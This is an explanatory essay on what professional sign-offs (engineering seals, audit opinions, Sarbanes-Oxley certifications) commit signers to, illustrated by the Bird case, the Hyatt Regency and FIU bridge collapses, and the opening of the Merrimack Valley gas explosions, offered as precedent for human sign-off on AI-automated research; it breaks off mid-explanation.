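# Professional sign-off as a precedent for automated research: engineering seals, audit opinions and executive certification

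## What does a professional's signature commit them to?

A professional sign-off is a formal statement by a named person or firm that work meets a standard, made so that others can rely on it. The signer has often done only a small part of the work. A licensed engineer seals drawings that junior engineers and drafters produced, an accounting firm signs an opinion on accounts that its client's staff prepared, and a chief executive certifies a report that dozens of employees assembled. In the United States, all three signatures carry legal consequences. A signer can lose a licence or a bonus over what the document contains, and a chief executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison.

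### Three signatures

State boards license engineers, and the boards' national association, the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), publishes a template statute for states to adopt or adapt. Under NCEES's *Model Law* (2023), a professional engineer is an individual who has qualified through education, training, experience and examination, and who cannot transfer the licence. The engineer signs finished plans and adds a seal, often called a stamp. The seal is "a symbol, image, or list of information" and contains no statement about the quality of the work. Its meaning comes from the surrounding law, above all the rule that the engineer must have been in responsible charge, meaning in direct control and personal supervision of the work. Building officials and contractors rely on the seal, as do the people who later use the building without ever seeing the plans.

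A company whose shares trade publicly must have an outside accounting firm audit its yearly accounts under standards set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). *AS 3101*, the PCAOB's standard for favourable reports, requires the firm to address its opinion to the shareholders and the board of directors. The firm states that, in its opinion, the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's financial position and results. "Material" limits the claim to errors of a size or kind that would matter to a reasonable investor. The firm also states that the accounts are management's responsibility, that it examined evidence "on a test basis" (by sampling), and that it planned the audit to reach reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence. The firm signs the report in its own name. It must name the engagement partner, the individual auditor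 with primary responsibility for the audit, in a separate filing, and may also name that person in the report.

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, as printed in GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, requires a company's chief executive and finance chief to certify every annual and quarterly report. They state that they have reviewed the report and that, "based on the officer's knowledge", it contains no untrue statement of a material fact. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls, its procedures for catching errors and fraud before the accounts come out. Section 906 of the Act adds a further certification requirement to the federal criminal code, and vLex's *18 U.S.C. § 1350* reproduces the text. Investors, who cannot audit the company themselves, rely on these certificates.

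### What a signature is for

The most obvious purpose of a signature is to settle in advance who will answer for the work if it is wrong. In a large project, each person does only part of the work, so after a failure each can blame someone else's part. Under PCAOB's *AS 1201*, the standard on supervising an audit, the engagement partner cannot use that defence, because colleagues' help with supervision and review does not reduce the partner's own responsibility. The Alabama Administrative Code has a similar rule for engineers, since it includes "legal responsibility" in its definition of responsible charge.

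Another purpose of the signature is to make the signer examine the work. An audit team has to finish its review before the firm releases the report, and the partner must personally read enough of the file to judge whether the important decisions were sound and the evidence supports the conclusions. Engineers face a stricter standard, at least according to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which says that an engineer who only reviews drawings after others have prepared them has not been in responsible charge. Someone who signs a document without reading it can still be held liable, but the public is then protected only by whatever care the fear of liability produced in the people who did the work.

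A professional's signature also gives other people something to rely on. Under the Alabama rule, a client may reasonably presume that the engineer they hired is the one providing the service. Shareholders rely on an audit opinion in a similar way, since they cannot inspect the company's books themselves. How much a signature can be relied on depends partly on the signer's relationship to the work or company. An audit firm must be independent of the company and must say so in its report. A chief executive isn't independent, so the value of their certificate comes from knowing the business from the inside and having something to lose by misdescribing it.

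Finally, a signature can give one person the power to refuse. When a project cannot go ahead without a seal, an engineer can stop it by withholding the seal. The Nebraska Administrative Code's *Direct Supervision of Work* requires the supervising engineer to have, and to use, authority to "change, reject, or approve" the work both while it is in progress and at the end. Training material from North Carolina's transportation department (NCDOT) lists a duty to notify the employer, the client and the regulators of the possible consequences if someone overrules the engineer and the public is in danger.

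Auditors can withhold approval partly or completely. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, a firm can give a qualified opinion, which means that the accounts are fair except for a named matter, give an adverse opinion, or state that it is unable to express an opinion. Section 302 doesn't give officers a similar range of options. An officer who doubts the report can get it corrected or decline to sign, and declining leaves the company without a certificate that the law requires.

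A signature can serve one of these purposes and fail at another. An employee can be held accountable for the work but have no real power to stop it if their manager will find a more willing colleague to sign. An independent reviewer may examine the work closely and still have no authority to change anything. Judging a signature therefore requires knowing what the signer had to do before signing and what would have happened if they had refused.

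### Levels of fault

Signers also differ in how much fault the law requires before holding them liable. At one end is strict liability, which requires none. According to Max-EuP 2012's *Strict Liability*, an encyclopedia entry on European private law, the injured person bears the loss under fault-based liability if the defendant took due care. Under strict liability, the person responsible for the danger pays even then.

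The other levels all involve fault of some kind. American lawyers often take their definitions from the American Law Institute's template for state criminal law, excerpted in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*. Under the Code, a negligent person should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk but was not. A reckless person consciously disregarded the risk. A person who acts knowingly is aware of the fact itself, or practically certain of the result. For criminal negligence the Code requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, but in an ordinary civil suit a simple failure to take reasonable care is enough.

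Suppose a spreadsheet shows 90 where it should show 60, and the signer signs the finished document without noticing. The number might be the load a beam can carry in a set of plans, in thousands of pounds, or the value of the stock in a warehouse in a company's accounts, in millions of dollars.

| Level of fault | What the other side must prove about the signer | Is the signer liable for the unnoticed 90? |
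|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Nothing about care or state of mind | Yes, however thorough the checking was |
| Negligence | The signer took less care than a reasonable person in that position would have | Only if a reasonably careful check would have caught it |
| Recklessness | The signer knew of a serious risk of error and went ahead | Only if, say, a colleague had warned that the spreadsheet was unreliable and the signer ignored the warning |
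| Knowledge | The signer was aware that the number was wrong | No |

The last row needs a qualification. Under the Model Penal Code, awareness of a high probability that something is true counts as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes otherwise. A signer who strongly suspects the 90 and deliberately avoids opening the spreadsheet is therefore still at risk of liability. A signer who sincerely trusts the staff and never looks is at much less risk, so a rule that punishes only knowledge gives people a reason to read less. Section 302 partly remedies this by requiring officers to certify that they have designed the internal controls so that material information reaches them. An executive who arranged not to receive that information would have trouble signing that part honestly.

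No single level covers all three professions. A client who sues an engineer or auditor for malpractice usually has to prove negligence, which depends on what the profession expects the signer to have done. An auditor who followed the standards but happened to sample other warehouses could miss the 90 without being negligent, because the firm never promised to count everything.

What an officer's signature commits them to depends on the provision. Section 906, which covers the criminal certificate, has two tiers of penalty, one for certifying a false report and a heavier one for doing so "willfully". According to The Federal Criminal Attorneys, a law firm, both require the officer to have known that the report was wrong. Certifying a report with the unnoticed 90 in it is therefore not a crime under that section.

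Civil liability is less settled. In *SEC v. Jensen*, a case about a failed water company, a federal appeals court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, can sue officers who certify false statements, according to Justia's summary. The court did not decide what state of mind the SEC has to prove. JD Supra reports that the majority cited another court's view that rules of this type do not require scienter (a guilty state of mind), while a concurring opinion would have required knowledge or at least recklessness.

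Section 304 of the Act makes the two officers repay bonuses and profits from selling shares after certain corrections to the accounts. The same court read it as applying even when someone else committed the misconduct. That comes close to strict liability for the officers, though someone must have committed misconduct. If the accounts were corrected only because a clerk honestly mistyped 60 as 90, the officers would keep their bonuses.

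### Who enforces each signature

State licensing boards discipline engineers. The sanctions in NCEES's template include reprimands and fines, and according to the NCDOT material, North Carolina's board can also restrict an engineer's area of practice or require a new examination. NCEES recommends that each board be an independent agency funded by its own fees rather than the state's general fund, so that outsiders can't use its funding to influence disciplinary decisions.

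Auditors of public companies answer to the PCAOB and the SEC. Congress created the PCAOB after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, as Accounting Today's *SEC targets auditing 'bad actors' with new enforcement team* recounts, and gave it inspectors to check auditors' work for cut corners and an enforcement arm. The PCAOB lacks the independence that NCEES wants for engineering boards. The SEC approves its budget and in 2026 cut the enforcement unit's share by 15%, a year after Republican lawmakers tried to fold the PCAOB into the SEC. Ho (2026), in *Audit Enforcement Actions Fall Sharply in 2025*, reports figures from the consultancy Brattle Group showing that the two regulators began 39 actions against auditors in 2025, down from 58 in 2024. Ho connects the drop with new leaders and a new enforcement philosophy at both bodies, so it is poor evidence that audits improved. The risk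 an auditor takes by signing can evidently change a good deal from year to year while the wording of the opinion stays the same.

Both regulators have since reorganised. In March 2026 the SEC advertised for managers to run a new group that will investigate breaches of auditing standards (National Law Review, *Reading Between the Lines*, 2026). In November the PCAOB set up five specialist enforcement units, one of which is called "super intelligence", according to CPA Practice Advisor (2026).

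The SEC also brings civil cases against officers who certify false reports. Only prosecutors can seek prison sentences, and under section 906 they have to prove that the officer acted knowingly.

The remaining enforcers are private plaintiffs. Clients and injured people can sue engineers under state law. Investors can sue over a false certificate under Rule 10b-5, the general federal ban on securities fraud, as the SEC pointed out in a 2002 release quoted in Cetient's *US Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jensen*. Investors must prove scienter, so a suit by one who lost money because of the unnoticed 90 would probably fail.

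### Automated research

In automated research, AI systems do most of the designing, running, analysing or writing. A person may still choose the question, read the result and put their name to it.

Much like the engineer or the engagement partner, that person answers for work they mostly did not do themselves. But most research has no licensing board, and no statute sets out what the researcher must have read or understood before signing, or which level of fault applies if the 90 should have been a 60. What should a human signature on such work mean?

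## What must an engineer have done before sealing a design?

An engineer may seal a design only after being in responsible charge of it. NCEES's template statute defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision. This leaves open how often the engineer has to look at the work, whether a phone call counts as supervision, and what happens when one engineer takes over from another halfway through. NCEES meant the statute to set out broad ideas and publishes separate model rules for the detail. State boards also write their own rules, which do not all settle these points the same way.

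### North Carolina's version

The *Rules of Professional Conduct* (2023) of NCBELS, North Carolina's board for engineers and surveyors, are much more detailed. Under the current version, which took effect in May 2024, an engineer who delegates work must still have "full professional knowledge of and control over the work", and four requirements follow.

The engineer must have and use the same authority as in Nebraska to change, reject or approve the work, and must do so through examination, communication and direction "throughout the development of the work". An engineer who first sees a design when it is finished has missed most of the period the rule covers.

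The engineer must also know the scope of the job, including its limitations and special requirements. The beam in the earlier example can carry 60,000 pounds, although the plans show 90,000. Nobody can judge whether 60,000 is enough without knowing what the client intends to put on that floor.

The engineer must also be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to show a command of the work. The engineer need not have done the calculation for a beam, but should be able to explain to a board member why the design has one long beam instead of two short ones with a column between them, beyond saying that a colleague chose it. This is probably the easiest requirement for an outsider to test, because it takes only a conversation.

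Finally, the engineer accepts full responsibility for the work, including the burden of demonstrating responsible charge, partly by keeping calculations, drawings and other documents. A board that suspects an engineer of sealing a stranger's plans therefore doesn't have to prove that no supervision took place. An engineer who supervised conscientiously but kept no records could fail to meet that burden.

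All this applies only within the engineer's own field. If the engineer isn't qualified to do part of a project, a licensed person who is qualified has to do it.

Before 2024 the rule was more about running a business. NCBELS's draft of the amendment, which prints the old and new wording together, shows that responsible charge used to include handling client contacts, controlling finances and overseeing employees' training. Tripp, the board's lawyer, explains in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge* that engineers could exercise it only over their own employees. They can now also exercise it over subcontractors and other outsiders, but they must keep records of how they did so. Tripp adds that hiring employees without supervising them adequately no longer satisfies the rule, though it probably never did, since the old wording also required supervision of "all job requirements".

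Tripp also reprints an older test by Stacey Smith, a former board member, with ten questions for engineers to ask themselves. Some are about the work, such as whether the engineer set the criteria and was involved from start to finish. Four are about the people who did it. The engineer should supervise them, be able to reach them easily, know their methods and abilities, and have trained them. The training question is hard to reconcile with the new rule, since an engineer who hires a subcontractor has rarely trained its staff. Still, the list is a reminder that supervising a person involves more than checking a drawing. For example, an engineer who knows that a colleague tends to forget about snow on the roof will check that the design accounts for it.

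### Proving supervision in New Jersey

Calculations and drawings alone may not show that the engineer who sealed a design was involved in it. New Jersey's rule on supervision, *Professional engineers* in the N.J. Admin. Code, requires engineers to keep whatever records are reasonably necessary to establish that they personally directed their subordinates and controlled the quality of the work. Marked-up drafts and dated meeting notes would presumably meet this requirement.

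The rule also lists three kinds of conduct that count as inadequate supervision: failing to personally inspect subordinates' work where necessary, failing to be available in person when the circumstances call for it, and giving the plans a "limited, cursory, or perfunctory review" in place of proper direction and quality control. The rule doesn't settle whether a long and careful review at the end would be enough.

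### Is a careful review enough?

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) does not consider review alone enough to justify sealing a design, however thorough the review. It says an engineer in responsible charge is active "from conception to completion" and either makes the engineering decisions personally or has authority over the people who make them.

NSPE is a membership society, so its position does not bind state boards. Its Board of Ethical Review gives opinions on anonymised cases, and NSPE's *Equipment Design Certification* recounts several about seals. In case 19-11, an engineer designed an interface between a manufacturer's alarm system and a client's existing speakers, then sealed the manufacturer's plans as well. The ethics board found that the engineer had not been in responsible charge of those plans, because the engineer had taken no part in the initial design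 and had no control over the manufacturer's changes. The ethics board thought it would have been far better to seal only the interface drawings and, if necessary, have the manufacturer find another licensed engineer to seal the rest.

The panel has not always insisted on involvement from conception. In 1964 it considered a state health department that put its district engineer's name and seal on plans reviewed by an assistant, even if the district engineer had never seen them. The panel concluded that only the assistant should sign plans that nobody else had judged. But it also accepted that engineers commonly sign their subordinates' work if they are familiar with it and have checked it, which seems closer to review than to involvement from conception. *Equipment Design Certification* itself notes that some state boards let engineers seal documents that they have "critically examined and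 evaluated".

### Bird v. Missouri Board

The Supreme Court of Missouri, in *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent, v. Missouri Board of Architects* (2008), had to decide whether an engineer could seal plans that someone else had largely drawn. The dispute began in April 2001, when the construction company Landmark Builders hired an architect, Allen McInnis, to design a warehouse and office in Independence. The city's planning commission rejected his drawings. McInnis revised them, billed Landmark an extra $17,000, and refused to seal the plans until Landmark paid.

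Landmark instead hired an engineer, Bruce Bird, to finish the job. Bird did structural calculations, worked out how much storm water would run off the site, revised the roof structure and moved a doorway. He then sealed every page. McInnis told the city that he had not authorised anyone to use his drawings, and he reported the drawings to the police as stolen. Bird asked to withdraw the plans.

Missouri's licensing board filed a complaint against Bird in 2003. The state's Administrative Hearing Commission, which heard the case first, applied two of the board's regulations. One allowed engineers to seal only documents prepared by them or under their "immediate personal supervision". The other defined such supervision as overseeing each step of the preparation and having input before the documents were complete. Bird had no working relationship with McInnis and had not supervised him, so the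 commission found Bird subject to discipline, although it acknowledged that he had thoroughly reviewed both his own changes and the architect's work. The board suspended his licence for three years, followed by a year of probation, but a lower court put the penalty on hold while he appealed.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the commission's decision. It reasoned mainly that the licensing statute determines who is responsible for a document and does not require the whole document to be the signer's original work. The statute required engineers to seal the final documents they had prepared or supervised, and it made them personally responsible for the contents. By sealing every page without a disclaimer, Bird had taken on liability for any defect in McInnis's plans as well as in his own changes, which in the court's view was the statute's purpose.

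The court also said that the commission had misunderstood whom an engineer must supervise. The supervision requirement is meant to ensure that unlicensed staff, such as drafters, work to professional standards. McInnis had his own licence, and the board could not require one licensed professional to supervise another.

The court then held that an engineer could have "prepared" plans without producing all of them from scratch. The statute did not say "drafted", and a stricter reading would bar engineers from copying a standard detail out of a textbook. Nothing in the record suggested that Bird had failed to check and recalculate the figures as appropriate, including those from the architect's firm, and the court counted this work as preparing the plans. It contrasted him with the engineers in the Hyatt Regency case, whose offence was failing to review drawings for which they were responsible.

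It probably helped Bird that nobody thought his plans were substandard. The court remarked that the complaint looked like part of the fee dispute between McInnis and Landmark, and that licensing exists to protect the public, not the income of licence holders. McInnis had sued Landmark for his extra fee and lost, and Landmark had won back the $15,906 it had already paid him.

Missouri's legislature reworded the statute two years later. The Missouri Revised Statutes' *Personal seal, how used, effect of* (2005) specified which documents engineers had to seal but did not directly forbid them to seal others. A 2010 bill from the Missouri House of Representatives adds a sentence requiring engineers to "either prepare or personally supervise the preparation of" everything they seal. FindLaw's copy of the statute still included that sentence in 2025.

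It is unclear whether the new wording would have changed the result. If recalculating everything counts as preparing it, Bird would still have complied. The same sentence makes engineers responsible for what they seal "whether prepared or drafted by another licensee or not", so the legislators evidently expected some engineers to seal other professionals' work.

### Involvement or responsibility

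NSPE wants the engineer to have been involved throughout. The Missouri court found it enough that Bird had reviewed the plans properly and then accepted full responsibility for them. Which rule is better depends largely on how much a reviewer can learn from a finished design.

A reviewer who recalculated the beam would find that it can carry only 60,000 pounds, but would not learn that the client had mentioned, in a meeting a year earlier, that a printing press was going on that floor. Someone involved from the beginning may know about the press, and about the other options the team considered and why it rejected them. They can also stop a bad idea before so much money depends on it that nobody wants to hear objections.

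One practical reason to accept a full review is that engineers retire, fall ill and quarrel with their clients. If only a person involved from the start could seal a design, Landmark would have had to pay McInnis whatever he asked or begin again with someone else. The court also thought that personal liability gives the signer an extra incentive to get the work right. A newcomer may notice mistakes that the original team no longer sees, if they have enough time and money to look.

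The rules for replacement engineers come close to combining the two approaches. Missouri's board adopted one in 2003, too late to apply to Bird, and North Carolina had almost the same wording until 2024. If the original engineer is unavailable, a successor can take responsible charge by performing all the professional services on the project, including the calculations, building code research, a design file and any necessary changes. The successor doesn't have to redo the drafting, but has to prove that they did everything else.

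North Carolina's current rule applies the same four requirements to a successor as to an engineer who delegates. These requirements are difficult to satisfy literally, because nobody can direct a design throughout its development after another engineer has developed it. The sensible reading is that the successor has to reopen the design, but the old clause was clearer about what that involves.

NSPE and the Missouri court seem to agree on one case, in which an unlicensed employee produces a complete set of plans without any engineer's involvement and an engineer then checks every figure. NSPE would not accept this as responsible charge. The court apparently wouldn't either, since it wrote that engineers may not seal an unlicensed subordinate's documents unless they directly supervised the work.

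The court's reasoning makes that restriction hard to explain, though. If checking and recalculating a set of plans amounts to preparing them, it shouldn't matter whether the person who first drew them had a licence. A licensed author's proven training and having something to lose might justify the restriction, but McInnis had refused to seal his drawings, so no professional had yet vouched for them when Bird received them. The court didn't have to resolve the point, because McInnis was licensed.

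### Plan stamping

Engineers use the term "plan stamping" for sealing plans that the signer neither prepared nor supervised. In North Carolina, this is misconduct under *General*, a one-sentence rule in the N.C. Admin. Code that makes no exception for designs that turn out to be sound.

Selling the use of a seal to strangers is an obvious abuse, but busy firms can drift towards the same thing. In Case 86-02, NSPE describes a chief engineer who sealed plans that his staff, some of them unlicensed, had prepared under his general guidance. The firm had too many projects for him to review every design in detail, and he believed that sealing them anyway was ethical. Under North Carolina's present rule, he would have to be able to answer detailed questions about each design, and it is hard to see how he could.

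Outsiders have trouble detecting plan stamping because a seal looks the same whatever the engineer did before applying it. In the main case in NSPE's *Equipment Design Certification*, an engineer who managed a public building had followed the design work on a new piece of equipment and knew who had done the various parts. She then saw that the paperwork the manufacturer had obtained from the state listed a responsible engineer she had not known was involved. That engineer's firm specialised in electrical work, but the equipment also needed mechanical and structural design.

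The ethics panel would not conclude from this that the other engineer had done anything wrong, because manufacturers sometimes bring in an outside engineer, who may learn the design well enough to take charge of it. The panel told the building manager to ask the engineer and the manufacturer about it, and perhaps to complain to the licensing board, depending on what she learned. She could not force either of them to show her anything. A licensing board with a rule like North Carolina's is in a stronger position, because under that rule an engineer who can't produce evidence of supervision has failed to meet the burden of proof.

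### Sealing only part of a design

An engineer who can vouch for only part of a design may limit the seal to that part. In North Carolina, two or more professionals can seal the same drawing if a note under each seal identifies the subject matter that person is responsible for. In Missouri, an engineer can attach a statement naming the documents or parts of documents the seal covers and disclaiming responsibility for the rest. Bird could have used such a disclaimer to separate his changes from McInnis's work, but he didn't, so he was responsible for the whole project.

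North Carolina's older rule applies the same idea to revisions, according to training material from ACEC, an association of engineering companies. An engineer who only revises someone else's plans has to identify, sign, seal and date the changes, often with a disclaimer that the certification covers only those changes.

Partial seals make each signature more accurate, but they can leave gaps. One engineer might seal a building's frame and another its wiring, with neither seal covering the holes that electricians will cut through the beams. Missouri's provision doesn't require that someone else take responsibility for the documents an engineer disclaims. NSPE's ethics code partly remedies this by allowing one engineer to coordinate an entire project and seal all of it, provided that the qualified engineers who prepared each technical segment have sealed their own segments. The coordinator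 then has a reason to check for gaps between the segments.

### Engineering that needs no seal

Much American engineering never receives a seal, and most engineering graduates never obtain a licence. They can work without one largely because states exempt certain employers (the industrial exemption). New Jersey's version, in the N.J. Admin. Code, covers employees of companies engaged in interstate commerce who do engineering only for their own company, unless the work affects public safety or health. Telecommunications companies have exemptions without that condition, and one covers those that mainly do research and product design. An exempt company can still be sued over a dangerous product, but no engineer has to take personal responsibility for the design before the company uses it, and none risks losing a licence by approving it.

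In January 2019, NSPE counted 53 states and territories that allowed licensing exemptions in some form, including 16 with an exemption for public utilities. NSPE's *Federal Safety Agency Challenges License Exemptions* (2020) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport and pipeline accidents, had identified 31 states that did not require a licensed engineer on natural gas pipeline projects. The figures of 16 and 31 presumably differ because the two organisations counted different things. Both are several years old, and some states may have tightened their laws since. Exemptions still existed in November 2023, when NSPE last revised its position calling on states to eliminate them.

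In *Licensure Exemptions* (2023), NSPE argues that exempt engineers do not have the same enforceable duties as licensed ones. It wants someone in the chain of decisions to have both technical expertise and "a duty to safety that overrides all other considerations". It does not claim that unlicensed engineers are incompetent, or that licensing everyone would prevent every accident.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME, 2014) defended the exemption, partly because licences are hard to transfer between states and continuing education requirements vary. It offered to reconsider if the overwhelming majority of boards adopted a simpler system of mutual recognition. It also wanted any state ending its exemption to do so gradually, to protect the jobs of engineers already in responsible charge. These objections concern the cost and inconvenience of licensing, and a state could address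 most of them without deciding whether NSPE is right about safety.

The NTSB has sided with NSPE, at least on gas. After the 2018 explosions in the Merrimack Valley, Massachusetts, it urged the governors of the 31 states that exempted pipeline operators to end the exemption.

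## What happened when sealed work went unchecked, or no seal was required?

An engineer sealed the structural drawings for the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, although no engineer had properly designed the connections that held up its walkways. On 17 July 1981, about a year after the hotel was completed, two of the walkways fell into a lobby where 1,500 to 2,000 people had gathered. The collapse killed 114 people and injured at least 186.

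### From one rod to two

*Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (Smith, 1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals' opinion on the engineers' licences, describes the design. The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one. In the original design, six steel rods ran from the ceiling down through both walkways, three on each side. Each walkway had six connections, where a rod passed through and supported a hollow steel beam. The steel fabricator, Havens Steel, had trouble making this arrangement and proposed two sets of six rods instead, one running from the ceiling to the fourth-floor walkway and the other from the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor one.

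The two walkways together weighed 142,000 pounds, or about 71,000 each. Divided among six connections, the weight of one empty walkway comes to roughly 12,000 pounds per connection.

| Load at one of the six hanging points, in pounds | One continuous rod | Two separate rods |
|---|---|---|
| Second-floor connection | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Fourth-floor connection | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| Rod between the fourth floor and the ceiling | 24,000 | 24,000 |

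With a continuous rod, the weight of the lower walkway goes straight up the rod to the ceiling, and the fourth-floor beam carries none of it. With two rods, the lower walkway hangs from the fourth-floor beam, so the connection there has to hold up both walkways. Similarly, if two people are hanging from a rope and the lower one lets go and grabs the other's ankles, the rope carries the same weight as before, but the upper person's hands carry twice as much.

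The change may have looked harmless because the ceiling and the upper rods carry 24,000 pounds at each point in either design, and only the load on the connection increases. When a technician at the engineering firm asked about the second set of rods, the project engineer, Daniel Duncan, replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept".

The National Bureau of Standards, the federal agency that investigated the collapse, found that the original connection had 60% of the capacity that the city's building code required, and that the connection as built had 31%. The change doubled the load on much the same connection, so its share of the required strength should have fallen by about half, as it did. The original design was already illegal, and the change made it worse. A third walkway, which hung separately and stayed up, had a "high probability" of failing at some point during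 its life.

### The checks nobody made

Duncan worked for G.C.E. International, the hotel's structural engineers. Jack Gillum, the firm's president, supervised him and sealed the drawings. Duncan testified that he had meant Havens to design the connections, as fabricators commonly did. But he left the loads off the final drawings, and the connections looked already designed, so Havens drew up its detailed plans on that assumption. Rechtien, an engineer and lawyer, points out in *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (2014) that either company could have designed the connection, but neither did because the drawings were unclear.

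The firm still had several opportunities to find the problem. Duncan did not do the necessary calculations when Havens proposed the second set of rods, but approved them and assured the architect that they were safe. Havens then sent its detailed plans, called shop drawings, for approval. G.C.E.'s own procedures called for a detailed check of connections like these, because the failure of one would bring down the whole walkway. The technician checked the sizes and materials of the steel, but nobody checked the connection before Gillum and Duncan approved the drawings.

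The best opportunity came during construction, when the lobby roof collapsed because of poor workmanship. The owner paid G.C.E. extra to check the design of the entire lobby, and Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The firm later reported that it had checked the walkways and found them satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof steel. The owner had done about as much as a client can do without hiring a second engineer.

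### What the seal made the engineers answer for

Missouri's licensing board brought a complaint in 1984. After 27 days of hearings, the state's Administrative Hearing Commission found Duncan and Gillum grossly negligent, and the board revoked both men's licences and the firm's certificate. The Court of Appeals upheld the revocations in 1988.

Gillum argued that his seal could not make him responsible for shop drawings that another company produced later. He testified that Havens's employees did not work under him, and that he could not accept responsibility for what they did without authority over them. The objection sounds reasonable, but the statute largely ruled it out. Like Bird, Gillum had sealed plans without a disclaimer, which made him responsible for the "whole" engineering project. The contract also required his firm to review and approve the shop drawings, so it could have rejected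 them.

The court refused to let responsibility for a connection pass to the fabricator because Missouri exempted fabricators' employees from licensing, so responsibility might end up with someone the board had no power to discipline. The court therefore called the engineer's duty non-delegable, meaning that others could do the work but the engineer would still answer for it. Engineers customarily relied on fabricators, but that custom could not override the statute.

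Gillum lost his licence partly for Duncan's failures and partly for his own. The commission found that he had neither reviewed the crucial drawing before sealing it nor made sure that someone else had. It defined gross negligence as conduct showing "conscious indifference to a professional duty", so an ordinary slip would not have been enough. Smith thought this standard was much the same as recklessness. The court added that the care an engineer owes grows with the harm the design could do, so inattention that might count as a slip in designing a garden shed can amount to indifference in designing a 35-ton walkway above a crowd.

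The engineers also objected that some of their errors had not caused the collapse. The drawings specified the wrong grade of steel for the rods, for example, but the rods didn't break. The court answered that licensing exists to protect the public, and that the board could have disciplined them even if the walkways had never fallen. In principle, a board can therefore act on an unchecked seal before anyone gets hurt, although this board filed its complaint more than two years after the collapse, which killed 114 people.

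The court treated G.C.E.'s failure to carry out a check required by its own procedures as evidence against the firm. Rechtien concludes that a policy a firm ignores may be worse for the firm than no policy at all. A cautious lawyer could conclude that firms should promise fewer checks, but that would not make buildings safer.

### The Florida bridge

At the Hyatt, one competent check of the connection would probably have revealed the problem. The pedestrian bridge at Florida International University in Miami collapsed in March 2018 after many engineers had looked at it. According to the NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), licensed engineers at the design firm, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had signed and checked the final calculations, and another firm, Louis Berger, had reviewed the design. Several companies had also seen cracks in the bridge.

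The bridge's main span was a 174-foot concrete truss with a single row of supports down the middle, and the NTSB could find no other bridge like it. The failure began at a node, a joint where the supports met the deck. FIGG had built four computer models of the bridge, but when it designed the nodes, it did not use the one that predicted the largest forces at the ends of the span. FIGG's calculations also assumed that workers would roughen the concrete at the joints so that the surfaces would grip. Its plans specified roughening elsewhere but not at these joints. Florida's general construction specifications called for roughening there, but investigators found that the builders had not done it.

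The span began to crack as soon as it had to support itself. On 24 February, workers removing the temporary supports heard a loud cracking sound and found a crack at the northern node. On 10 March, contractors moved the span into place over an eight-lane road and, as planned, released the tension in steel rods inside the last diagonal support. The cracking got much worse, and some cracks were more than 40 times as wide as engineers generally accept in reinforced concrete.

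The construction company, MCM, sent FIGG photographs of the cracks and asked what to do. FIGG replied on 13 March that it did not see a safety issue, and the engineer of record, who had professional responsibility for the design, left a voicemail saying the same with Florida's transportation department. He went to see the cracks on the morning of 15 March. According to minutes kept by the inspection firm, Bolton, Perez, he said they looked more significant in person than in the photographs. At a meeting an hour later, he still told the university, the state and the contractors that there was no safety concern.

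FIGG decided to tighten the rods again to return the span to its state when the cracks were smaller. But cracked concrete doesn't recover its strength when the load changes back. Because the diagonal met the deck at about 32 degrees, tightening the rods pushed the joint sideways with about 1.6 times the force that pressed it together. Workers had just finished when the span fell onto the road, where traffic was waiting at a red light. Six people died and ten were injured.

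Florida's guidelines required a licensed engineer to sign and seal design changes. The engineer of record told investigators that he had not considered the tightening a change, because it restored an earlier condition, and nobody outside FIGG reviewed it. Bolton, Perez learned of the plan only at the meeting that morning. The firm asked for a written procedure and an outside review before the repair work began, but received only a verbal description of the tightening procedure. The seal on the original plans gave little protection against work that someone could describe as leaving the plans unchanged.

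The engineer's assurances also made it easier for other people to go ahead. The day before the collapse, the company that was to tighten the rods asked MCM to have the engineer analyse the bridge first. MCM answered that FIGG had already evaluated the cracks and confirmed they were not a safety issue. The NTSB later faulted MCM, FIGG, the inspectors, the university and the state for not stopping work and closing the road. They all had reason to worry, but the engineer was the one professionally responsible for judging whether the cracks were dangerous, and he had already said they were not. He was also judging his own design, so recognising the danger would have meant admitting his firm had made a serious mistake.

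### What the second firm reviewed

Florida required an independent review because the bridge was unusual. FIGG had planned to have one of its own offices do it until the state insisted on a separate firm. The state's manual described the review as a comprehensive verification of the design, using different software and methods from the original engineer's. The university also required the reviewer to sign and seal a letter certifying the final design.

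Louis Berger first quoted $110,000 for the review. It told FIGG that this covered very thorough work, including building its own models, and that a lower fee might mean less effort. Two competitors bid $85,000 and $63,000. MCM eventually agreed to pay $61,000 for the review. The price alone doesn't show what Louis Berger left out, and a cheaper review can still be good if it concentrates on the riskiest parts.

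The manual's language was broad, but it did not specifically require reviewers to check every node, and no guidelines specifically called for them to examine the stages of construction. The bridge failed at a node while it was under construction. The NTSB judged the review incomplete and recommended that future reviews cover both the nodes and the construction stages. ISHN's *Multiple errors, inadequate peer review led to pedestrian bridge collapse in Florida* reports that the NTSB also determined that Florida's transportation department had not qualified Louis Berger to do this kind of review. The firm had assured FIGG by email that it was prequalified.

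### The Merrimack Valley explosions

Six months after the bridge collapsed, gas explosions and fires in and around Lawrence, Massachusetts, killed an 18-year-old man, sent 22 people to hospital and damaged 131 buildings. Columbia Gas of Massachusetts had been replacing an old cast-iron pipe under South Union Street with a plastic one, using plans that no licensed engineer had sealed.

According to NTSB's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), gas reached the neighbourhood through stations that reduced its pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch to about 0.5. Each station had two regulators, one as a backup. Each regulator had a sensing line, a small pipe that measured the pressure in the street's main pipe. If that pressure fell, the regulator opened further to let in more gas.

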